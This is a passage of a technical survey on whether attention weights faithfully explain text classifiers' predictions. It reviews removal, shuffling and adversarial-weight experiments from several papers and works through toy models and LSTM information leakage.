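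### Removing hidden states from trained classifiers

Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden states whose removal changes the output. They deliberately chose this as an easier test than whether the weights explain the effect of input words. They used Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted into five or ten ratings.

Half of their models applied attention to all the words at once. The others applied attention hierarchically, first to the words in each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors, and the tests covered only the sentence weights. Each kind had three versions: one with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes in only two neighbours on either side, and one with no encoder.

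One test compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight to that of removing a random item. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and where it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher.

The predicted class rarely changed. In the hierarchical recurrent model for Yahoo questions, removing the top sentence changed the class in 8.7% of texts where removing the random sentence did not. The reverse was true in 1.3%, and each removal changed the class on its own in 0.5%. Neither removal changed it in the remaining 89.6%, although the texts average only about six sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. For example, a question about sport might mention sport throughout.

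In a broader test, they removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by attention multiplied by that gradient. In a two-class model with a linear decoder, the gradient ranking orders tokens by their logits and the product ranking orders them by their contributions, with the constant b left out of both.

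Attention often did better than the random order but worse than the gradient or the product. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. So the information missing from the attention weights was mostly in the token logits, which a heat map doesn't show.

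Token logits alone are not enough either. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the top item in the gradient ranking changed the class less often than removing the most attended item. A hidden state may point strongly towards the chosen class but have too little attention weight for its removal to matter. In every model, removing the top item in the product ranking changed the class more often than removing the most attended item.

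The encoder made a large difference. With attention over all the words, recurrent models often did not change their decision until most of the hidden states were removed, even though these texts usually have hundreds of tokens. Convolutional models changed their decision much sooner, and models without an encoder changed theirs even sooner. Without an encoder, attention was generally at least as good as the gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many hidden states.

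This comparison is better evidence than the late changes. A late change of class need not mean that irrelevant tokens predict the answer. In a two-class model, the class can change only if the average of the remaining logits is negative. Neither model A nor model B has a negative token logit, so no order of removal could change either model's predicted class, although removing "dreadful" lowers model B's probability to 0.58. A test that counted only changes of class would miss this difference between the models, but the change in output probabilities, which Serrano and Smith measured for single removals, would show it.

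### Highly attended inputs that count against the prediction

Readers of a heat map usually assume that a darkly shaded word supports the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each example, they removed the input with the highest attention weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. If it rose, they counted a violation. For explanation methods that give negative scores, they removed the input with the largest absolute score and checked whether confidence changed in the direction the score's sign implied.

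They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results. Deleting the input and replacing it with a mask token both measure versions of the replacement effect, while setting its attention weight to zero comes close to measuring the removal effect. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but it also hides any difference between the measures.

The experiments covered six tasks, from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. In the non-transformer models, including LSTMs and convolutional networks with additive or dot-product attention, the most attended input counted against the prediction in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random weights. In two transformers that answer questions about images, the figures were 45.4% and 46.8%, so attention was barely better than random weights. A separate experiment on Yelp and SST found more violations in models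 with more nonlinear layers.

Liu and colleagues think the problem is that attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. In one of their examples, the model classifies a Yelp review as negative. The review mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and attention gives both phrases positive weights although they push the prediction in opposite directions. To test this explanation, they multiplied attention by the full gradient, by only its sign, and by only its absolute value.

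| Score | Violations on Yelp | Violations on AG News | Violations on VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The sign clearly helps, but the absolute value helps at least as much, even though it leaves every score positive. This is probably because the absolute value changes which token ranks first. A heavily attended token with a logit near zero no longer ranks first, and tokens with large contributions tend to support the prediction because the contributions must add up to it. Attention times gradient, which nearly equals the contribution, has both advantages.

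More familiar tests of faithfulness don't detect this problem. For one of the transformers, Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples with different violation rates, and the groups scored about the same on four standard tests. Those tests mostly remove or keep a large part of the input at once, so one misleading word at the top of the ranking has little effect on the score.

The violation test is also limited because it records the direction of a change but not its size. "Truly" in model B would count as a violation if it had the most attention, even though its hidden state favours the prediction. In model A, removing the hidden state at "truly" raises the output probability by less than 0.001, but the test would treat "truly" the same as a word that nearly reversed the decision.

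## Whether the condition is necessary or sufficient for faithful attention

Tutek and Šnajder argue that attention can be faithful only if irrelevant tokens do not predict the answer. They imagine an oracle that tells us which tokens in a text are relevant to the decision. Because the output logit is a weighted average of the token logits, attention can move to irrelevant tokens that have high decoded probabilities and leave the output nearly unchanged. If the weights could have been very different without changing the output, they do not show what the output depended on.

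The averaging follows from algebra and holds for any linear decoder. Jain and Wallace tested empirically how freely attention weights can change in trained networks. What the weights can show if they can change freely is more disputed, and most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections concern this question.

### Shuffling the weights of trained classifiers

Jain and Wallace ran the encoder on each text, kept the hidden states fixed, and shuffled the attention weights among the tokens 100 times. They recorded the median change in output probability across the shuffles.

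Over many shuffles, every token gets the same average weight, so by the identity, the output logit is on average the plain mean of the token logits. Since most tokens in a long text are irrelevant, most shuffles move the largest weights onto irrelevant tokens. Across all 120 orderings of the five weights in "the film was truly dreadful", the median change in the output probability is 0.013 in model A, where every token predicts the answer, and 0.26 in model B, where only "dreadful" does so strongly.

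Many of the trained networks' outputs behaved like model A's. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one token had a large weight but shuffling the weights still changed the output little. In the review that calls a film a waste of time, the median change in output was 0.006. The clearest exception was the Diabetes task, where shuffling changed the output a lot for patients with the disease.

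In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) attribute the general result to the similarity of the hidden states. They measure it with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and their mean, which is 1 if all the states point the same way. In their LSTM networks, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. For randomly directed vectors, it was 0.25 on SST and 0.02 on Anemia and Diabetes. Any weighted average of vectors in a narrow cone stays inside the cone, so very different weights can produce similar averages.

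Conicity is only a rough guide, because two nearly parallel vectors can still differ in their dot product with w. The Diabetes network had a higher conicity than the Anemia network (0.61 against 0.46), although the weights matter most in the Diabetes task.

Tutek and Šnajder measured the effect of shuffling on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of positive texts a network finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. They also replaced the trained weights with uniform ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new networks with uniform weights from the start. The table gives the F1 points lost in each case, all with additive scoring.

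| Task | New network trained with uniform weights | Uniform weights put into a trained network | Shuffled weights put into a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| IMDB | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from their small losses that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments. This seems premature for 20 Newsgroups. A network can learn to tell baseball from hockey without attention, but one trained with attention may still rely on its weights. Tutek and Šnajder's network lost about 10 points when they made its attention weights uniform, and the version with dot-product scoring lost 35.

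The losses from shuffling loosely fit the claim that attention moves freely where irrelevant tokens predict the answer. AG News has the highest average decoded probability (0.887) and the smallest loss, while Anemia has the lowest (0.568) and the largest loss. However, 20 Newsgroups doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the second-highest average and the second-largest loss. Five tasks with very different text lengths cannot settle the matter, and Tutek and Šnajder note that longer texts are more fragile in any case.

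### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace also searched directly for weights that differ as much as possible from the trained ones while changing the output probability by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it, one takes the midpoint m of the two sets, α and α′, and averages how far each lies from it:

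JSD = ½ Σ α_t ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ α′_t ln(α′_t / m_t)

The result is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when no token has weight in both sets. Swapping the weights of "the" and "dreadful" in the five-word example gives 0.27.

The search often got close to the maximum. In the "waste of time" review, it moved the attention to the word "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Even where the trained network had concentrated its attention on one token, they could often find very different weights that gave almost the same output.

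A high divergence shows only that attention has moved to tokens that had little of it before. In a film review of 179 tokens, it may have moved from one word of praise to another. Tutek and Šnajder call the new weights plausible if they only redistribute attention among relevant words, and counterfactual if they put much of it on irrelevant ones. The weights in the "was" example are counterfactual, but an average divergence doesn't show how many of the others are.

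In almost every model, other attention weights can produce the same output as the trained ones. With T tokens, the weights must sum to one and produce the given output logit, so they can vary in T − 2 directions, or 177 in a review of 179 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point less formally, saying it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found what they were looking for. In model B, weights of 0.64 on "dreadful" and 0.36 on "the" give the same logit as the original weights, 2.05. Most of the attention is still on "dreadful", so this alternative gives no reason to doubt the original heat map.

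*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) handles the surplus freedom by splitting attention into an "efficient" part, which determines the averaged hidden states, and a remainder that can vary without affecting them. It reports that the efficient part alone reproduces the model's predictions, and that different efficient parts give different predictions. The second claim must have exceptions for a two-class linear decoder, because two different averages can have the same dot product with w. Removing the remainder therefore still leaves attention free to move between tokens with equal logits, which is the freedom at issue here.

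### Weights the network would not produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace's experiments treat attention weights as independent of the network, although the network computes them from its hidden states using a scoring function trained jointly with its other parts. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, and did not show that a single network could produce such weights across a whole dataset. They concede that their alternative weights may be unlikely under the trained scoring function.

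A related worry, which *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) attributes to Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that altered weights put the model in a situation unlike its training. This matters little with a linear decoder. Any set of weights gives an average of the hidden states, and the decoder applies the same dot product to that average, so the token logits still predict the output. If the average passes through nonlinear layers first, the output could differ from that prediction.

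To test whether a network could learn such weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network with a loss that penalised differences from the first network's output probabilities and rewarded differences from its attention weights. A multiplier λ set the size of the reward. The table shows the networks with the highest F1 among those that reached an average divergence above 0.4.

| Task | F1, original | F1, imitator | Average change in output probability | Average JSD |
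|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So one network can have quite different attention on a whole dataset and predict equally well. With a larger reward, the IMDB imitator reached a divergence of 0.615 and kept an F1 of 0.905. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* describes the experiment as showing that the weights cannot change significantly without affecting performance, but that claim is too strong given these numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that most of their results support the view that attention is easy to manipulate. They maintain only that Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how easy it is.

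Their claim that networks seldom reach such weights unless trained to do so is better supported. With λ at zero, the second network was trained only to match the original's outputs, and its attention ended up close to the original's, with average divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. They also trained eight networks in the ordinary way from different random starting values. The weights were much the same each time on SST but varied widely on Diabetes texts with a negative label, so very different weights are not unusual on those texts.

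Tutek and Šnajder repeated the imitation experiment but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. A network trained to copy another's outputs must also copy its mistakes, which probably leads it to rely on the same patterns in the data and so to have similar attention. They also did not know which words were relevant, so they could not tell whether a large divergence in attention meant an absurd explanation or another reasonable one.

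The imitator also has its own encoder, which may store information at different positions than the original network does. Its weights can therefore differ even if attention in the original could not move. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* similarly objects that the experiment is no longer about the ordinary network. Jain and Wallace's tests with fixed hidden states are more direct evidence that attention can move to irrelevant tokens, though they don't show whether training would ever choose those weights.

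### What a network's own weights can show

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The weights the network actually uses may explain its output even if other weights would have led to the same output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on this argument to justify reading attention weights over the sentences of a legal case, though it also checks how the predictions change without the most attended sentences.

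Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether trained attention weights are arbitrary by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The network had to use the weights it was given to average its word vectors. The table shows its F1 with weights from four sources, the last being imitators trained to have very different attention.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
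|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were at least as useful as those the simple network learned itself. The imitator's weights were worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDB. Anemia is an exception, partly because the imitator used there differed less from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which tokens predict the label.

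That seems right about how the words relate to the label, but faithfulness is about how they relate to this network's output. Model A's weight of 0.60 on "dreadful" would be excellent guidance for a network that receives one word at a time, but model A hardly needs the hidden state at that word.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what it means for an output to depend on a token. If it means that the token contributed to the output, model A's weights can still be called faithful even if attention can move freely, because alternative weights don't change what "dreadful" contributed. But the weight is misleading if dependence is about what would have happened without the hidden state at "dreadful". Tutek and Šnajder's argument works only for this second, counterfactual meaning.

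Wiegreffe and Pinter write that if an explanation need only be plausible, it makes no difference that others exist. But if it should convey how a model gets from inputs to outputs, they accept that attention doesn't let us understand a model that could make the same prediction with very different attention weights. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of their work, recommends testing each model on its own task instead of drawing one conclusion about all models.

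Two recent papers on newer kinds of model measure attention and output separately. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) treats a change in attention weights as necessary but not sufficient evidence that its mechanism changes what the model generates. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) first confirms that its intervention moves 16–24% of the attention in language models, then checks whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

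Even for counterfactual dependence, distrusting all weights that can move without changing the output is too strict. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", each with a token logit of 3. Attention could move from one to the other without any effect, but a heat map that shades either word gives a fair idea of why the model classified the review as negative. The argument is sound only if it concerns movement onto irrelevant tokens, so an output that stays the same when some weights change is not in itself a reason to distrust them.

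### Fragile predictions

Tutek and Šnajder agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that it is not necessarily a fault if a model's prediction stays the same when its attention weights are altered. But they count it in a model's favour if the prediction changes, because fewer sets of weights are then compatible with the original prediction. If a prediction stays the same only while the attention stays roughly where it is, the heat map at least describes something that the output depended on.

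The token that the model depends on may still be the wrong one. Suppose that in model B "film" and "dreadful" exchange both their weights and their logits, because the encoder has moved the sentiment information back from "dreadful" to "film". Now "film" has 60% of the attention and a token logit of 3.2. The network is as fragile as before, and the median change under shuffling is again 0.26, because the effect of shuffling does not depend on which words the logits belong to. But an irrelevant token now predicts the answer, and the heat map highlights the wrong word. After presenting their results on fragility, Tutek and Šnajder write that they must still determine whether a high weight on a hidden state reflects the importance of the corresponding word.

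### How much attention must stay on relevant tokens

The condition does give a guarantee that fragility alone cannot. Measure all logits in the direction of the predicted class. Let no irrelevant token have a logit above ε and no relevant token a logit above Z, with Z greater than ε. If relevant tokens have a share r of the attention, the output logit cannot exceed

rZ + (1 − r)ε

To stay within δ of the original logit z, the output must be at least z − δ. Solving for r gives

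r ≥ (z − δ − ε) / (Z − ε)

If the right-hand side is negative, the condition guarantees nothing, and relevant tokens may need no attention at all.

In both hypothetical models, the relevant tokens are "truly" and "dreadful", and they start with 0.80 of the attention. In model A, the highest irrelevant logit is 1.9, at "film", and the highest relevant logit is 2.1. In model B, these logits are 0.1 and 3.2. The table shows how much attention the relevant tokens must receive for various values of δ.

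| Permitted fall in the logit (δ) | Needed in model A | Needed in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 |

With no tolerance, model A looks as constrained as model B, because even its tiny differences between logits matter. But if we let the logit fall by δ = 0.25, which lowers either model's output probability by about three percentage points, all the attention in model A could lie on irrelevant words, while more than half of it in model B must stay on "truly" and "dreadful". Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01 on the change in probability corresponds to a δ of about 0.10 here.

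The guarantee depends on the tokens with the most extreme logits. A single irrelevant token with a high logit can cancel it, even if the other 1,926 tokens in a discharge summary are neutral, so a low average decoded probability is not enough to ensure it. One very strong relevant token also weakens the guarantee. If "dreadful" had a logit of 8 in model B and the output were still 2.05, relevant tokens would need only 0.22 of the attention at a δ of 0.25.

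When irrelevant tokens are neutral, moving attention to them lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its label. For example, if every irrelevant token has a logit of zero, "dreadful" has a logit of 3.2, and irrelevant tokens get 99% of the attention, the output logit is 0.032 and the probability is 0.508, so the model still calls the review negative. A network could therefore satisfy the condition perfectly and lose no F1 from shuffling. The label changes only if irrelevant tokens have logits that favour the other class. If each had a logit of −1, "dreadful" would need about 24% of the attention for the model to still call the review negative.

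This probably explains the odd behaviour of the Diabetes task. When Tutek and Šnajder altered the weights, F1 fell to zero, so the network no longer correctly identified any diabetic patients. Under uniform weights the output is the average token logit, so in these patients' summaries the average must favour "no diabetes". If ordinary words also favour "no diabetes" in other patients' summaries, they predict the correct answer there, and attention should be able to shift without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace found this asymmetry in their own network, where they could seldom find very different weights for diabetic patients but often could for the rest.

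The example also shows that the condition can be too strict. The network's evidence for "no diabetes" is mostly that the summary doesn't mention the disease. A confident output requires at least one token with a high decoded probability for "no diabetes", but a reader might find no word in the summary that supports that answer. A confident output on such a text violates the condition if neutral means a probability of 0.5. If neutral means the base rate, the network can give "no diabetes" a probability of about 83% from neutral tokens alone.

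### Misleading weights in a model that meets the condition

The guarantee covers the total attention on relevant tokens, but not how the network divides it among them. Suppose a text has two relevant tokens with logits of 4.0 and 1.0 and attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and every other token is neutral and gets no attention. The condition holds, but the two tokens contribute 1.2 and 0.7 to the output logit. The heat map therefore gives the darker shade to the token that contributed less. Removing the second token's hidden state, so that all the attention goes to the first, would raise the output logit from 1.9 to 4.0.

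Trained networks clearly tend to put more attention on predictive tokens, but the most attended token is often not the most predictive one. Snell and colleagues checked whether the most attended token was among the top 5% of tokens in the text by lexical probe, the probability of the correct label if all attention lies on one token. It was in the top 5% in 60% of IMDB texts, 48% of AG News texts and 25% of SST sentences, compared with 5%, 6% and 8% expected by chance. The test is stricter for SST because most of its sentences have at most 20 tokens, so the top 5% is only the highest-ranked token.

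A relevant word's hidden state can also hold evidence from another relevant word. In "the acting was fine and the script superb", an encoder could carry evidence from "superb" back to the hidden state at "fine", which would then decode to a high probability of a positive review. The condition would still hold, because both words are relevant and it rules out only transfers to irrelevant words. The network might then put most of its attention on "fine", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the mild praise for the acting determined the prediction.

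### Faithful weights in a model that violates it

An irrelevant token may have a high decoded probability and almost no attention. If we change model B so that "the" has a logit of 3.0 and a weight of only 0.001, and move the rest of the attention on "the" to "film", the output logit is still about 2.06. Removing the hidden state at "dreadful" lowers it to 0.34, while removing the one at "the" changes it by less than 0.001. The heat map is as good a guide to this output as the original was, even though the model now violates the condition and all its attention could move to "the" without lowering the output.

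Training can be slow to shift attention to "the" in such a case, because the effect of a token's attention score u_t on the output logit is α_t(z_t − z), which is tiny when the weight α_t is tiny. Here a small increase in the score of "dreadful" would raise the output logit about 700 times as much as the same increase for "the". A predictive token can therefore receive almost no attention for a long time, unless changes to the shared scoring function happen to raise its score.

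Tutek and Šnajder could rightly answer that nobody can recognise this good case from the heat map alone. A particular set of weights can be faithful without meeting the condition, but their argument does establish that something like it must hold for a reader to trust confident outputs without seeing the token logits. Someone who can see the logits needs only to check that no irrelevant token has both a high logit and a substantial weight.

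Tests that remove the least attended items cannot detect the difference. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting irregular time series, sets the three largest or the three smallest weights to zero, rescales the others and measures the change in prediction error. Masking the smallest weights had almost no effect, which the paper cites among its evidence that the attention is faithful. But with a linear decoder, removing an item whose weight is near zero has almost no effect whatever its logit, so nearly any model would pass that half of the test.

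Another exception arises when the oracle is a human, because attention can faithfully show that a model made a bad decision by relying on tokens the human would call irrelevant. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on an actor's name, which has the only high logit in the text and receives most of the attention. The model violates the condition because a human oracle would call the name irrelevant. But if the hidden state holds only the name, the heat map shows exactly what the model relied on, which anyone trying to repair the classifier would want to see.

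### More than two classes

With three or more classes, even the guarantee about confident outputs fails. In the three-token example from Snell and colleagues, the best weights fall on two tokens and not on the third, which has the highest decoded probability for the correct answer. The output is confident even though no single token supports it. If the oracle marks the two attended tokens as relevant, the model meets the condition because no irrelevant token has a high decoded probability, but the decoded probabilities don't indicate which tokens produced the answer.

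To show that such cases are rare, Snell and colleagues computed the optimal attention weights for a translation model, which chooses among thousands of words. For 53% of the output words, the position with the largest optimal weight was also among the top 5% by lexical probe, far above the roughly 7% expected by chance. The two measures still disagree for nearly half of the words, though most of those disagreements are presumably milder than the constructed example, in which the highest-ranked token gets no attention.

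## Why irrelevant tokens come to predict the answer

Words that are equally common in both classes end up close to neutral in Sun and Lu's classifier, which has no encoder, but many of them predict the answer in an ordinary recurrent classifier. Both networks use the same kind of decoder and loss, so the difference comes largely from what a recurrent encoder can do and what training doesn't prevent it from doing.

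### What training corrects

For a single text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Let y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and let P be the output probability of the positive class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output logit is P − y, and a hidden state enters that logit only through α_t(w · h_t). If we hold the attention weights fixed, the loss falls fastest when h_t moves in the direction

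(y − P) α_t w

This raises every token logit in a positive text and lowers every one in a negative text. The size of the push depends on the token's attention weight and on how far the network still is from the right answer, not on whether the word is relevant. "Film" and "delight" therefore get the same push if they have the same weight.

A network without an encoder has only one vector for "film", and the gradient updates from positive and negative reviews roughly cancel. A recurrent encoder produces a different hidden state at "film" in each review. If the encoder can carry the review's sentiment to that position, the hidden state there can raise the logit in positive reviews and lower it in negative ones, which reduces the loss on both.

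Tutek and Šnajder conclude that the lack of a word-level objective likely causes unfaithful attention, since nothing in the loss makes a hidden state represent its own word. This can be only part of the cause, because a network without an encoder has no word-level objective either. The encoder must also be able to move information between positions.

### Leakage and overwriting

An LSTM moves information through a running vector c_t, called the cell state, from which it computes the hidden state:

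c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ ĉ_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ĉ_t is the new content, which depends on the current embedding and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t all have entries between 0 and 1. If an entry of the forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell state keeps 67% of the old content in that entry after 40 tokens, compared with 13% at 0.95.

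After the left-to-right pass reads "delight" and stores its sentiment in the cell state, the sentiment stays there until a forget gate removes it. The network would have to learn to remove it, and the loss doesn't penalize keeping it. The right-to-left pass carries the sentiment to the words before "delight" in the same way, so even a single bidirectional layer can spread it to every position in the review.

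In his thesis, Tutek separates two faults. In "lateral information leakage", information from neighbouring hidden states overpowers information from the word at that position. In "vertical information blockage", the gates erase the word's own information. Blockage is overwriting if other content replaces that information, but it can also occur without replacement. For example, if the input gate is close to 0 at "film" and the cell state holds nothing about sentiment, the hidden state contains little about "film" and still decodes to a neutral probability.

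Only leakage can make an irrelevant token predict the answer. Blockage matters because an attention weight on the hidden state at "film" then tells us little about the word "film", whatever the decoded probability.

To measure blockage, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. They took 1,000 words, collected up to a million occurrences, and sorted the embeddings and the hidden states separately into 1,000 clusters. The mutual information is high if a hidden state's cluster predicts the cluster of its word's embedding. For comparison, they also computed the mutual information for a network that adds each embedding to its hidden state, and they consider that value close to the best a network could realistically reach.

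The table gives their results with additive scoring for the most frequent words. The fourth column is the second divided by the third, and the last repeats the average decoded probabilities from above.

| Task | Ordinary network | Embedding added back | Share retained | Average decoded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 | 35% | 0.887 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 | 36% | 0.811 |
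| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 | 46% | 0.712 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 | 49% | 0.625 |
| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 | 71% | 0.568 |

The average token predicts the answer better in tasks where the hidden states retain less about their own words. The order of the five tasks is the same if we use Tutek and Šnajder's random sample of words instead. This suggests that leakage and blockage usually occur together, though there are only five tasks and the first two are nearly tied. Low mutual information is also ambiguous, because the hidden state for "good" may reasonably land in a different cluster when it incorporates a preceding "not".

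Tutek measures leakage indirectly, by how much performance drops when he shuffles the attention weights or makes them uniform. F1 changes only when a predicted label changes, so he also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the output probability and the true label. If "the film was truly dreadful" is labelled negative, uniform weights raise the Brier score by 0.003 in model A, where every token predicts the answer, but by 0.086 in model B, where only "dreadful" strongly predicts it.

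By these measures, Tutek finds less leakage in plain recurrent cells, which have no gates, than in LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler gated design). He attributes this to the plain cells overfitting more slowly. Plain cells are also known to carry information poorly over long distances, which would reduce leakage by itself.

Tutek and Šnajder also suspect that leakage happens only when the model is confident. They base this on a sentence that the ordinary network scores at about 0.5. The network's decoded probabilities for that sentence look much like those of the networks they trained differently. But if the encoder had copied an undecided answer to every position, all the decoded probabilities would also be near 0.5, so the example doesn't show whether leakage occurred.

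### A keyword whose signal moves

Snell and colleagues built an artificial task where the relevant token is known. Each text is a sequence of 40 numbers drawn from 1 to 40, which serve as its words. The label is positive if the text contains the number 1 and negative otherwise. Positive texts contain 1 exactly once, and the two labels are equally common. The researchers kept the attention weights uniform throughout training.

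Uniform weights make it hard for the network to keep the evidence at the keyword. Suppose the network must output a logit of 3 for positive sequences and −3 for negative ones, which gives the correct label a probability of 95%. If the encoder carries no information from the keyword to the 39 other tokens, their logits are the same whether or not the keyword is present, on average −3. The keyword then needs a logit of 237, because (237 − 39 × 3) / 40 = 3. If the encoder can carry the answer to all 40 positions, a logit of 3 at each is enough.

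Snell and colleagues tracked the logit at the keyword, the next position, and the last position of the positive sequences, along with the average over each sequence. They used logits because the probabilities were all close to 1. If each hidden state contained information only about its own word, the keyword's logit should be far above the average, and the logit at the next position should be no higher than at the last position. If information spread only to nearby positions, the logit at the next position should also be above average.

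Early in training, the second pattern held. The logit was highest at the keyword, then at the position after it, and the last position was about average. After long training, the last position had by far the highest logit, followed by the position after the keyword, and the keyword had fallen to about average. A network that then put its attention on the position with the highest logit would highlight whatever number came last.

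They don't explain why the last position scores highest. One plausible reason is that the left-to-right pass has processed the keyword by then, wherever it occurred. An LSTM can also keep adding to its cell state after the keyword, so the signal could grow with each further token. That would explain why the logit at the keyword is lower than the one right after it.

Real texts show a related trend. On all their datasets, Snell and colleagues trained a network with uniform attention and compared its token logits with the attention of an ordinary network. As training went on, the agreement rose and then fell. The toy task probably exaggerates how far the signal moves, because attention doesn't stay uniform in ordinary training. But the task does show that a relevant token can have a high logit early in training and lose its lead later, even if the data don't change.

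### How attention comes to follow the token logits

Training also changes the attention weights. The derivative of the output logit z with respect to a token's attention score u_t is α_t(z_t − z), so training on a positive text raises the score if the token's logit z_t is above z and lowers it if z_t is below z. Attention should therefore move towards the tokens that best predict the correct label.

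This pull weakens as the token logits become more alike. For "dreadful" it is 0.60 × (3.20 − 2.05) = 0.69 in model B, but only 0.60 × (2.10 − 2.03) = 0.04 in model A. Once the encoder encodes the answer in every hidden state, training can barely correct the attention weights.

It may therefore matter whether attention concentrates on "delight" before or after the encoder spreads the answer to other tokens. If attention concentrates first, the weights on the other tokens shrink, and so does the gradient that would make "film" predict the answer. If the encoder spreads the answer first, the token logits become similar and the attention weights may change little.

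Snell and colleagues describe ordinary training as two approximate stages. The network first learns which words occur with which label, while the attention weights are still nearly uniform, and then learns to attend to those words. To test this, they compared the most attended token of an ordinary network with three other rankings of the tokens in the same text. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the most attended token was in the top 5% of each ranking.

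| Task | Chance | Lexical probe, same network | Lexical probe, network trained with uniform attention | Attention trained on frozen random hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 63 | 65 | 19 |
| Amazon reviews | 6 | 62 | 52 | 15 |
| IMDB | 5 | 60 | 53 | 9 |
| AG News | 6 | 48 | 39 | 17 |
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 35 | 18 | 8 |
| SST | 8 | 25 | 20 | 14 |

A token's lexical probe is the probability of the correct label if all attention is on that token. In the fourth column, a network that never learned to distribute attention still gives high probe values to many of the tokens that an ordinary network attends to. The last column comes from a network in which only the attention layer was trained and everything else was frozen at its random starting values. Its attention weights were much less similar to an ordinary network's. So a network can learn which words predict the label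 without learning attention, and it can hardly learn attention until it has done so. The evidence is weaker on SST, where the two columns differ by only six points. The fourth column also slightly overstates the agreement, because it gives the highest value reached at any point in training.

The 60% agreement between attention and the probe is hard to interpret on its own, so Snell and colleagues trained the same network again from different random starting values and compared its attention with the first network's. On IMDB, the two networks' agreement passed 60% when the second network's accuracy was 87%, and such networks finish training at 90%. Attention therefore matches the probe about as closely as a nearly trained network's attention matches a fully trained one's.

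In another test, the network had to copy sequences that each contained the same 40 words in random order. Every input word occurs with every output word equally often, so counting which words occur together doesn't show which input word matches which output word. The network failed to learn the task in some of the 20 runs. When each sequence used 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, it learned the task in every run.

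However, attention can't always follow the token logits. When the task was to rearrange the input by a fixed permutation, the probe values under uniform attention behaved as they did in the copying task, but the network never learned to do the rearrangement. The scoring function didn't give the right positions high scores, although the information was there.

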